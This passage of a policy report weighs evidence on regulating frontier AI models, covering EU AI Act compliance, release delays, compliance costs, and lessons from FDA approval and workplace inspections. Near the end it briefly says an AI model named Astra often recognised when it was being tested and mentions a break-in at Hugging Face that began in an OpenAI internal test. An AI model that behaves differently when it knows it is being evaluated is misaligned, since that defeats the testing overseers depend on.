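The EU's duties for the most advanced models applied for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission says that during that year its AI Office received information from providers and held technical discussions to improve how they assess and reduce risks. The first year was therefore much like cooperative review, except that providers already had legal duties and knew when enforcement would begin.

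The Commission, which runs the code of practice scheme, says most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. This overall judgement indicates wide participation, but it is much weaker evidence of how well any one company follows the code.

The AI Office has since begun to use its new powers. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models. The requests are not findings of a breach, but they are binding, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one or gives a misleading answer. If the office publishes any of the answers, they could provide the first comparable evidence on a large group of companies.

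The available evidence doesn't show that companies that signed the code behave better than those that refused. Meta publicly declined to sign in July 2025, while Mistral signed. A year later, Meta had risen to fourth place in the AI Safety Index and Mistral was last. Two companies are too few to show that signing has no effect, and Mistral's refusal to answer the survey may have lowered its grade. Even if signatories scored higher on average, that could reflect which companies chose to sign rather than an effect of signing.

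### Whether legal duties raise compliance

Existing scores do not show whether companies meet legal duties more often than they keep voluntary promises. No study has scored legal duties with the method that produced the 53 per cent average for the White House commitments. The AI Safety Index comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because SB 53 took effect between its last two editions. Of the five American companies' grades, one rose, two fell and two stayed the same. Of the three Chinese companies' grades, two fell and one stayed the same.

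These grades show no clear improvement under the law, but they are a poor test of it. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which may have lowered some grades, and it scores many things SB 53 does not require. The Chinese companies also face their own rules, so their grades do not show what would have happened without regulation.

There is better evidence for a narrower effect. The Future of Life Institute found that the five American companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, which suggests that the law influenced what they wrote. But all five were already on METR's early-2025 list, months before SB 53 passed, so that law cannot explain why they had frameworks in the first place.

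*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirror industry practice. High compliance with such laws would be unsurprising, because companies would mostly be doing what they already did. The laws could still prevent backsliding or bind a new company that cares less about safety, but the record is too short to show either effect.

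Legal duties can also raise a score without making companies keep more of their promises. Suppose companies keep 80 per cent of their promises but publish evidence for only half of those. A study that relies on public documents would give them 40 per cent. If a law then made them publish all the evidence, their score would double even if they kept no more promises. Conversely, under confidential reporting, companies could improve a great deal without any change in their public scores.

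The data support the claim that legal deadlines lead companies to write and publish more about safety, but they do not establish that companies keep more of their commitments when the law requires them to. Scoring the same companies by the same criteria every year, including the material they now send to governments in confidence, would give better evidence. California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office are in the best position to do this, and they could publish the totals without revealing details of any incident.

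## Effects on release dates, costs and competition

Even when companies fully comply with a requirement, it can delay a model, add to its cost or discourage newcomers from building one. Delay is easiest to study in Europe, where the same companies sell much the same products as in the United States. According to Euronews (2026), companies that launch late in the EU most often blame the AI Act, data-protection law or the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open up to rivals. Only the AI Act deals with the safety of AI models, so delays due to the other two are weak evidence about the effects of pre-release review.

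### Model releases in the EU and the UK

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 per cent of the releases reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 per cent for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

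Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model available at the time. British users never waited for the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, but developers in the EU could use it through the API as soon as Americans could.

GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases, apparently treating the EU and the UK as separate cases. It tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power or limited language support. Data protection was the main legal obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video met more difficulty than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release.

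The Act had little time to do so, however, because its duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and enforcement began after the data end. The researchers also had to infer causes from public sources, and a company may blame a law it dislikes rather than admit that its product wasn't ready. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), the AI Act was cited to explain OpenAI's European delays in 2024, before its duties for general-purpose models applied. OpenAI may have been preparing for those duties, but the example shows why a company's explanation isn't enough to establish the cause.

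Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that this was because the companies had become more commercial and better at compliance, or because regulators had clarified how data-protection law applies to language models.

A comparison of the EU with the UK gives some support to the second explanation. Their data-protection laws are broadly similar, but the EU had more delays, which GovAI attributes to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld multimodal models, which handle more than text, from the EU but released them in the UK, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Companies may therefore care as much about how soon a regulator explains a law as about the law's content.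 If so, the Commission could reduce delays under the AI Act by answering developers' questions early, without weakening any of the Act's requirements.

### Siri AI, Muse and dots

The longest recent delays concern assistants rather than the models that run them. Apple presented Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, on 8 June 2026. Apple claims that EU regulators rejected every proposal it made for launching the assistant on iPhones and iPads under the DMA (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple says that giving rival assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude the same access to its devices as Siri would endanger users' privacy. The Commission rejects this argument, according to Heute's *Apple-KI*.

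People in the EU can use Siri AI on a Mac if they change the language settings. The AI Act applies to Macs as well as phones, whereas the DMA dispute covers only iPhones and iPads, so the AI Act is very unlikely to be the obstacle to release on those devices. Even without the dispute, Siri AI would have been limited for many Europeans because it worked fully only in American English. *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026) adds that Apple's customers in China must wait too.

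The absence of two other assistants, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, from the EU is harder to interpret. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) attributes it to the combined effect of the EU's rules on data protection, interoperability and AI. But 葉 (2026), in *歐洲AI發展遲滯恐流失科技人才 Brick Token執行長示警*, reports that in early October Muse was available only in the United States and Canada, and dots only to some paying customers in the United States. Most of the world didn't have them yet either, so an ordinary staged launch could explain much of their absence from the EU.

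The table gives the dates for the Apple features. The date for the earlier launch of Apple Intelligence comes from Infobae's *Apple aplazaría varios meses la llegada de Siri AI* (2026).

| Product | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Law mainly cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | End of March 2025, about five months later | DMA |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Autumn 2026 | Late March 2027 at best, by one journalist's estimate | DMA |
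| Siri AI on Macs | Autumn 2026 | Available with changed language settings | None |
| Muse | United States and Canada by early October 2026 | Largely unavailable in mid-October | No single law |
| dots | United States by early October 2026 | Largely unavailable in mid-October | No single law |
| Public models from four leading developers, January to May 2026 | Various dates | No delays found | None |

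### China's filing figures

The EU has no approval step, so release delays there cannot show how long approval would take. China's filing requirement is a better guide, but the published figures give only the number of completed filings, not how long each took.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services completed national filing between April 2024 and the end of 2025, 446 of them in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* lists 48 more for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert counts 72 for March and April. The monthly average fell slightly, from about 37 in 2025 to 30 in the first four months of 2026. Slower processing by officials, fewer applicants or the New Year holiday could explain the drop.

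Even a steady rate doesn't show how long companies waited. If 37 companies apply and 37 finish every month, each might have waited two weeks or six months. The figures also omit applications that officials rejected and services that companies never submitted.

In China, a filing duty has coexisted with hundreds of new services a year. Companies can use a simpler procedure, registering with local regulators, for applications that use a model someone else has already filed. In 2025, 330 applications or functions were registered this way, about 43 per cent of all new entries. This lets a small company build on a filed model without repeating the national procedure, and other governments could copy the arrangement.

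### Compliance costs per model

There are few estimates of what developers spend on compliance, and the main one comes from a group that wanted stricter rules. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (December 2023) put the cost at 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of total investment in a model trained with between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. It used the European Parliament's version of the bill, the most demanding under consideration, and described its assumptions as very conservative. But it came out before the final text of the Act and well before the code of practice, so nobody could yet know what an acceptable model report would involve.

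For a model that cost $500 million (an invented figure), the range would be $350,000 to $6.7 million. If a delayed release costs $20 million a week, as assumed earlier, the higher amount equals the cost of a little over two days' delay. So a developer would gain more if the regulator answered quickly than if the form were shorter.

The relative cost also depends on whether one measures it against spending or revenue. A company at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier could have $1 billion in AI spending and only $50 million in revenue over three years. A $6.7 million bill would be 0.7 per cent of its spending but 13 per cent of its revenue. Investors may accept that in a company they expect to grow, but the burden is much heavier than for an established developer with billions in sales.

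*How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the free-market think tank AEI, reports California's official cost estimates for rules in a neighbouring field, which require businesses to assess the risks of processing personal information. The state expected the rules to cost all the businesses together $89 million to $354 million in the first year, then 15 to 30 per cent of the first-year average in later years, or about $31 million to $62 million. It priced the work at $56.40 an hour, an average of the wages of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers. People who can test a model for help with cyberattacks are scarcer and cost much more, so a frontier developer's costs cannot be estimated by multiplying its hours of work by this rate.

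The Commission has acknowledged that there is not yet evidence of the AI Act's practical effects, including its burden on firms of different sizes. King & Spalding, a law firm, calls this admission an indictment of the whole approach and describes the Act as "legislating by hypothesis". The firm cites late guidance and unfinished standards, but these concern the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, so the criticism applies less directly to frontier models. Its narrower criticism, that the Commission should have been collecting cost data from the start, is fair, since a year of informal exchanges with developers gave the Commission a good opportunity to do so.

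### Apps after the EU's data-protection law

The best-known study of how a European technology law affected newcomers is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022). It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019, and compared apps released before and after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. The comparison adjusted for the apps' age because new apps took time to show up in the data.

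The number of new apps fell by 47.2 per cent (the estimated coefficient is −0.639 in logarithms, and 1 − e^−0.639 ≈ 0.472). About 100,000 existing apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but around 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. By the end of 2018 the store had lost about a third of its apps.

The apps that left had a combined market share of only 3.3 per cent on average, so users lost little from their departure. They lost more from the new apps that were never released. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers cannot tell beforehand which apps will succeed. A law that discourages the half of new apps that look least promising therefore also prevents many successes. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users' long-run benefit from apps fell by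 32 per cent, without counting privacy gains that users might not notice. Privacy did improve somewhat, as the share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 to 44 per cent.

This is a comparison of apps before and after the GDPR, without an untreated group. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps from EU developers left, compared with 37.7 to 50 per cent in six other countries, including India and Japan. The GDPR covers anyone who processes data on people in the EU, so it could have driven out foreign apps as well. But a cause unrelated to the GDPR could also have produced these figures.

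Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) propose such a cause. They argue that Google carried out its first large purge of outdated and low-quality apps after announcing in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements. Google's store lost 116,654 apps on a single day almost two months before the GDPR took effect, which looks more like a decision by Google than thousands of separate decisions by developers. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable drop.

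Janßen and colleagues had ruled out other Google policies because of their timing. They also note that the apps that left had received fewer updates and more often asked for sensitive permissions. Both facts are equally consistent with an effect of the GDPR and with a purge of neglected and intrusive apps, so it is doubtful that the GDPR drove out a third of apps.

The fall in new apps is better supported, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. The decline began before the law took effect, which is consistent with developers preparing for it, but a maturing market could produce a similar decline. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The GDPR very probably reduced the supply of apps, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

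### From millions of apps to a few frontier models

Most apps earn little, so a few hours of legal advice can turn a small profit into a loss. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training will not abandon a model over the same bill. The GDPR also reduced what apps could earn, and 38 per cent of surveyed developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. A safety test before release does not take away a developer's main source of income unless it leads to a ban.

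The difficulty of predicting success does carry over from apps to AI. If nobody knows which new company will build the next important model, a law that deters a few newcomers could deter that one. With only a handful of companies at the frontier, losing one competitor would matter far more than losing one app among millions, and no statistical method could reliably detect the loss. The study gives more reason to worry about broad laws that cover every company using AI than about laws limited to the largest developers.

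### Whether secret rules favour large companies

Cooperative review can also disadvantage newcomers. In September, a coalition of more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish its review framework. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. The August briefing had largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026).

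A company that has read the framework can prepare its staff and documents, build the review into its launch plan and tell customers what to expect, while one that hasn't may learn the procedure only when it has a model to submit. Investors and large customers may then prefer the company that can answer their questions, even if the two models are equally good. This advantage comes from knowing the framework in advance, so it would exist even if the review were short and cheap.

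A common reply is that rules for frontier models don't apply to small companies at all. CSIS observes that American bills usually combine a high compute threshold with one for revenue or computing costs. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that California's revenue threshold also counts affiliates' revenue, so a large group cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its model in a small subsidiary. The compute count also includes later fine-tuning.

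These thresholds have a safety drawback. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* reports a warning from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that thresholds based on computation could cover harmless systems and miss smaller models that pose real risks. If a government exempts small companies, the exemption may cover some dangerous models.

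The reply is much stronger for California's law than for the White House framework. A start-up can add up its computation and conclude that SB 53 exempts it, but it can't check itself against the framework's threshold, which is classified and based on cyber capabilities, so that a small but specialised model might cross it. The reported exemption for open-weight models would spare some of the companies left out of the briefing, but they know of it only from anonymous accounts. An unbriefed company can still release its model without a review, so its disadvantage, which nobody has yet measured, lies in contracts and reputation.

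The White House could remove most of it with little downside by publishing the procedure and keeping only the benchmark classified. This would also help developers outside the United States, who were even less likely to be invited.

### Customers who wait for a model or lose it

Most companies that depend on frontier models do not build them. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, expect the voluntary review to affect the competitive position of few of these companies, because customers usually all face the same delay. The exception is when a competitor becomes a trusted partner and gets the model early. Some developers gave selected customers early access before the June order, but the order gives the government a part in deciding who gets it.

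A delay that affects everyone can also harm customers. If a developer plans to fix a security flaw in its next model, a 30-day review may leave customers with the flaw for another month. Hayes and colleagues add that small companies may have to take engineers off other work to build a temporary solution. Letting developers release urgent fixes for existing models separately would avoid much of this harm.

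A long wait could have lasting effects on European companies. 葉, drawing on foreign news reports, relays a warning from Edwin Mata, who runs the European company Brick Token. He says the disadvantage accumulates, because companies with early access train their staff and win customers before others can start. Euronews (2025) similarly says that users outside the EU have settled ways of working with a product by the time Europeans receive it. Both opinions are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of lost sales or jobs.

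A planned delay is easier for customers to manage than a sudden loss. They can schedule around a 30-day window, but those who relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight and did not know when it would return. As a hypothetical example, suppose a suspension costs a company $50,000 a day for 18 days, or $900,000 in total, and keeping a second supplier's model ready costs $100,000 a year. If the second model would prevent the whole loss, it is worth paying for when the yearly chance of such a suspension is above about 11 per cent. Hayes and colleagues advise customers to make switching possible and not to promise their own clients an unreleased model.

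Following this advice costs companies money even in years without a suspension, so a count of delayed models would not include all the costs of unpredictable government action. Customers abroad are particularly exposed to such action. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now limit European access to frontier models more than regulation does, because developers have restricted some models to trusted partners and the US government has shown that it will use export controls.

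## Evidence from the approval of medicines and medical devices

Medicines and medical devices provide some of the best data on mandatory approval. In the United States, companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug or a high-risk medical device. The rules have been in place for decades, so researchers can compare hundreds of decisions with known dates, whereas only a handful of companies release frontier AI models. Researchers can also count outcomes such as repeat operations and safety warnings. Europe applies different rules to many of the same devices, so they can sometimes follow one product under two systems.

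### Negotiation before the decision

A drug company starts with laboratory and animal tests, then plans trials in people. It can meet FDA officials early to discuss what evidence it will need. Since 1962, companies have had to submit their trial plans to the FDA, which can stop a trial or order changes at any point (Peltzman, 1973, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*). After the trials, the company submits its results, and the FDA decides whether the drug is safe and effective for its intended use.

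Devices go through a similar process if they sustain life or could do serious harm. According to *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020), the FDA has substantial influence over the design of their trials, including the length and the outcomes measured. The trials can involve thousands of patients and cost tens of millions of dollars. The maker of a medium-risk device can often take a shorter route, which may take only months, by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

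Approval regimes therefore include much of the negotiation that supporters of cooperative review want, but under them a company cannot sell its product if the talks fail. This gives the company a strong reason to settle the trial's design early, since measuring the wrong outcome could delay its product by years.

The FDA also asks committees of outside experts to vote on some products. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, studied more than 1,500 committee members at 110 meetings over seven years. Members with financial conflicts of interest were 18 per cent more likely than others to vote for a new device, but no more likely to vote for a new drug. The device result came from votes for products made by competitors of the companies the members had ties to. One explanation is that an approval makes the next similar device easier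 to approve. A government that appoints outside experts to review AI models should therefore ask about ties to the developer's rivals as well as to the developer.

### The 1962 drug amendments

Before 1962, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse it. The 1962 amendments also required proof that the drug worked. They gave the FDA control over trials and removed the time limit, so a drug had to wait for approval.

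Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning previously unsold drugs with a single chemical formula. The average fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, he fitted a statistical model to the years 1948–62, using the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 a year to the amendments.

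This is a strong conclusion to draw from 15 yearly observations. The method attributes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 to the law. The thalidomide disaster, in which a drug caused birth defects in Europe, preceded the law and could have made companies more cautious even without new rules.

A comparison with Britain gives some support to the estimate of a large effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54 per cent. The shortfall against the statistical model in the same later years was 66 per cent. Peltzman thought the British figures understated the effect, because the cost of meeting American rules could also discourage British companies that sold drugs in the United States.

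Peltzman estimated that, with fewer new drugs, patients lost far more from the absence of effective ones than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones. He put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. He judged the drugs' value mainly by what people bought, which would be a poor guide if, as the law's supporters believed, exaggerated advertising misled doctors. He reports that using expert ratings instead did not change the conclusion. The estimate excludes safety, which he treated separately.

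Peltzman's work was controversial. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on it in the same journal, and a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policymakers and their advisers gave such evaluations. Grennan and Town object, more usefully, that Peltzman's analysis doesn't address how much evidence a regulator should require. This matters because a law can demand too much evidence even if some is worth having.

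The amendments are also a poor match for most AI proposals. The FDA could already block unsafe drugs, and it had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. So Peltzman measured the effect of adding proof of effectiveness to an existing safety review, whereas AI bills mostly concern safety. The closest parallel to proof of effectiveness is the FRONTIER Act's requirement that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

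### Approvals just before a deadline

In 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a drug. By 2001, after review deadlines were introduced, the average was 19 months. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that, under the system in place in 2008, the FDA promised to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, although no law required it to meet the deadline.

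Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs by when the FDA approved them and found that those approved shortly before these deadlines were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs that got more time and scrutiny.

Officials did not assign drugs to early or late decisions at random, so the deadline may not be the cause. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them might be decided just before the deadline. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, the drugs that got extra time should have done at least as badly, and they did not. The result is stronger evidence that a deadline can lead to hurried approvals than that faster review is always less safe, since a well-staffed agency might finish early and still review carefully.

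A deadline could also lower the quality of AI reviews, especially if the testers have few staff. The effect would differ under the 30-day window in the June 2026 order, because the testers do not approve models and the developer can go ahead even if they have not finished. A right to a short extension when tests reveal a specific danger would help under both mandatory and voluntary review, but under voluntary review the developer would have to agree to it.

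### Coronary stents in Europe and the United States

Grennan and Town studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold the heart's arteries open. They used monthly prices and purchases from 372 American and 416 European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. In Europe, manufacturers could choose among more than 70 private organisations to certify that a stent was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required proof of effectiveness, usually from large randomised trials.

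European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, compared with 11 in the United States. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier on average. But by the time a stent went on sale in the United States, its trials had typically included 1,313 patients, compared with 280 in Europe. Only a fifth of the products entering Europe had a published trial.

To find out whether the extra testing was useful, Grennan and Town studied stents that were on sale in Europe while still in American trials. European doctors' use of these stents became steadier over time and increased on average, as one would expect if the doctors were learning from the trials. Use of stents without American trials showed neither pattern, even though doctors had been about equally uncertain about both groups at the start. Doctors learned almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically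 recorded which stents led to which results.

Grennan and Town then estimated that the combined benefit to users and manufacturers would be greatest with 16 to 17 months more testing than Europe required, which is statistically indistinguishable from American policy. The next table shows how this result depends on the assumptions. The lower figures are for the case where manufacturers drop stents whose profits would not cover the cost of testing, and the higher figures are for the case where every stent still reaches the market.

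| Assumptions | Best length of extra testing | Gain over the European rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 16–17 months | 3.9–6.3% |
| Quality of new stents half as uncertain | 0–1 month | 0–0.1% |
| Quality twice as uncertain | 18–19 months | 10.2–13.1% |
| Trials one-fifth as precise | 0–1 month | 0–0.1% |
| Trials five times as precise | 9–11 months | 12.6–14.5% |
| No earlier stents on the market | 7–8 months | 3.7–5.4% |

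More testing is worthwhile when products vary greatly in quality and the tests can tell good ones from bad. Running very imprecise tests for longer gains almost nothing. Very precise tests are much more valuable, but they can be shorter. When there are no older products to fall back on, waiting harms patients more, so the best testing period is shorter.

Europe also benefited from American testing that its own rules did not require. When Grennan and Town accounted for this, their estimate of the gain from stricter European rules fell to between 1 and 2.7 per cent. Governments could also benefit from one another's AI testing, but only if they can see the results, so a classified benchmark would not help other countries.

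These estimates don't measure the value of safety review itself, because both systems required it. They also assume that regulation doesn't affect the supply of newly invented stents, so they would miss the loss if American requirements stopped companies from starting work on some products.

### The penalty for going first

For companies with a new kind of device, unclear criteria may matter more than strict ones. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk device to the FDA spent 34 per cent (7.2 months) longer in review than the next one, which implies reviews of roughly 28 and 21 months. She put the cost of the delay at more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. The sample was 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the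 Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

The time FDA staff need to understand a new technology does not seem to fully explain the delay. Stern studied devices that used technology the staff knew well but received a new product code because their design had changed, such as implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The first device under each new code still took longer.

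Reviews became faster once the FDA published its criteria. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that review times fell by about 6.6 months for drug-coated stents, 5.5 for other stents inside blood vessels, 4.9 for catheter devices that treat abnormal heart rhythms, and 2.8 for heart valves. This evidence covers only four kinds of device, and the FDA may have published guidance when it was ready to work faster anyway. But the defibrillator example suggests that experience without published criteria is not enough to speed up reviews.

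Small companies made up a smaller share of pioneers in devices (6.9 to 17.2 per cent) than in drugs (36.4 to 54.5 per cent). The two industries differ in many ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of regulation. Drug pioneers have not faced the same penalty as device pioneers. Stern's thesis cites earlier research in which the second drug in a market waited just over a week longer for approval than the first. Strict approval therefore doesn't have to put pioneers at a disadvantage.

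This lesson applies to AI better than most because it depends on how a company prepares for review, not on how medicines work. A developer that has not seen the White House's framework is in much the same position as a pioneer with no guidance. But a company can train an AI model to do well on a known test, so the government should publish the abilities it tests for and the consequences of a bad result, but not the exact questions.

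### Priority review and lighter requirements

Regulators can speed up access by moving a product to the front of the queue or by asking for less evidence. Rising and Moscovitch (2015), in *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices*, studied 27 devices that the FDA approved under priority review between January 2006 and August 2013. The main trials had a median length of three years and ranged from three months to about seven years. Moving a device up the queue does little to shorten its trial. If most of the time before an AI release likewise goes into the developer's own testing and repairs, a faster government decision will bring the release forward only slightly.

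In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers uses FDA records, patents and insurance claims to study what happened when the FDA eased its requirements for some types of device. He finds more and better new technology, especially from smaller and less experienced companies. More companies entered the market, and the prices of procedures fell. Severe adverse events did not increase, and they declined for mature technologies and where companies faced greater liability.

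This is good evidence that a regulator can relax approval requirements without making products less safe, provided that other protections remain. Rogers suggests that product standards and liability took the place of review before sale, which fits Shavell's argument for using liability and regulation together. But officials had reason to choose devices they thought suitable for lighter review. The results therefore support easing requirements for familiar AI models more than easing them for the first model with a dangerous new ability.

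Evidence on the effects of stricter rules is weaker. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, notes that until recently, claims that the EU's newer device rules reduced innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. It describes a formal model in which a longer assessment uses up part of a device's patent life. In this model, three extra years of protection for high-risk devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13 per cent. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and patents probably matter less to AI developers, whose products lose value mainly when a rival releases something better.

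### How far the lessons apply to AI

Drug law covers dangerous testing as well as sales. Some American doctors had received thalidomide for experimental use even though the FDA had not approved it for sale, and concern about such trials helped bring about the 1962 amendments. An October 2026 opinion piece in Observer leaves this out when it proposes treating AI models like drugs, with companies free to develop them in the laboratory and outsiders testing them thoroughly before general release. Testing AI models can also be dangerous, since the break-in at Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. A faithful copy of drug regulation would therefore include rules for testing them.

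The comparison is weaker for what reviewers measure. A stent trial can count how many patients need another procedure within a year, but no single outcome covers everything people do with a general-purpose model. AI tools with a defined medical purpose fit this system more easily, and *The Regulation of Medical AI* (Stern, 2022) studies tools that the FDA already regulates as devices. For frontier models, reviewers could define outcomes for a few hazards, such as success at a particular kind of cyberattack, but passing those tests would not show that the model was safe in general. Drug approval has a milder version of this problem, because doctors can prescribe an approved drug for a condition that its trials did not cover.

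AI models can also recognise that they are being tested, as Astra often did. In the stent study's terms, this makes a test less precise, so lengthening it may achieve very little. Governments would do better to improve the tests before lengthening them. This is the most useful lesson from Grennan and Town for AI, and it doesn't depend on their figure of 16 to 17 months.

That figure cannot apply to AI directly, because developers replace models within months, so even a short delay can use up much of a model's commercial life. Stern estimated that the pioneer's extra 7.2 months equalled 16 to 21 per cent of the time it could expect to have the market to itself. If a model stayed ahead of its rivals for six months, a hypothetical figure, a 30-day delay would take up a similar share of that time, about 16 per cent.

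However, AI testing can be much faster. The extra time in American stent trials came mainly from recruiting more patients, whereas AI testers can run thousands of attempts at once if they have enough computing power. Harms that depend on how people use a model over months would still take time to appear.

Approval is also harder to apply to AI models because a developer can alter a model's behaviour or give it new tools after release, whereas an approved drug keeps the same formula. Repeating a full review after every change would be impractical. Small changes could get a lighter check, as "substantially equivalent" medical devices do, but a small change to an AI model can have large effects. To qualify for the lighter check, a developer would need to show by testing that the model's dangerous abilities and safeguards had not changed much.

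Finally, Grennan and Town's calculation includes benefits to users and manufacturers but not harm to outsiders. The same calculation for AI would therefore undervalue tests that prevent harm to outsiders, such as the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

For stents, Grennan and Town estimate that monitoring after sale, if it were as informative as a clinical trial and added no cost, would remove the need for extra testing before sale and raise the combined benefit by up to 18 per cent. AI developers can collect data on use far faster than hospitals can follow patients, so monitoring could replace some testing for frequent, minor harms, but not for catastrophes or for models whose weights the developer can no longer recall.

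## Evidence from inspections, audits and industry self-regulation

Regulators of pollution and workplace safety oversee thousands of firms that are already operating, whereas a drug regulator makes its main decision once, before sale. This has let researchers compare ways of choosing which firms to inspect and how to pay auditors, sometimes in experiments. The evidence is more directly relevant to flexibility than the studies of medicines are, although the hazards are more ordinary than those of frontier AI.

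### Inspectors who choose where to go

The pollution control board in the Indian state of Gujarat decides which factories to inspect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to double the inspection rate for a group of factories, on condition that the added visits were random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose itself.

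The experiment changed both the number of visits and the board's freedom to choose. To separate the two, Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model of the board's decisions and used the experiment to set its key values. They found that half of the factories get less than one inspection a year, while those the board expects to be dirtiest may get ten. In simulations, inspections the board targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. The board achieved this with poor information, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

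However, random selection is a weak benchmark. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a programme in which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some workplaces by lottery. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a machine-learning model predicted that inspections would prevent the most injuries. Inspecting those where the model predicted the most injuries would have been nearly as effective. The two studies support targeting, but neither compares an experienced official's judgement with a good predictive rule.

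A government that reviews a handful of frontier models can examine all of them, so it mainly has discretion over which dangers to test for and how long to spend on each. Testers who know the models well should have that discretion, but those who know little about them may do no better than choosing at random.

### Safety inspections, injuries and jobs

Between 1996 and 2006 California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones, and Levine presented the results to Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of compensation claims by 26 per cent. The effect lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied.

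The estimated effect on employment was a 2.7 per cent increase, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to 5.8 per cent, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The estimate for sales is much less precise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −8.4 to 8.8 per cent, so a substantial loss is possible.

The researchers counted compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can make a safer firm appear more dangerous. Levine notes, for example, that reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them for poor records.

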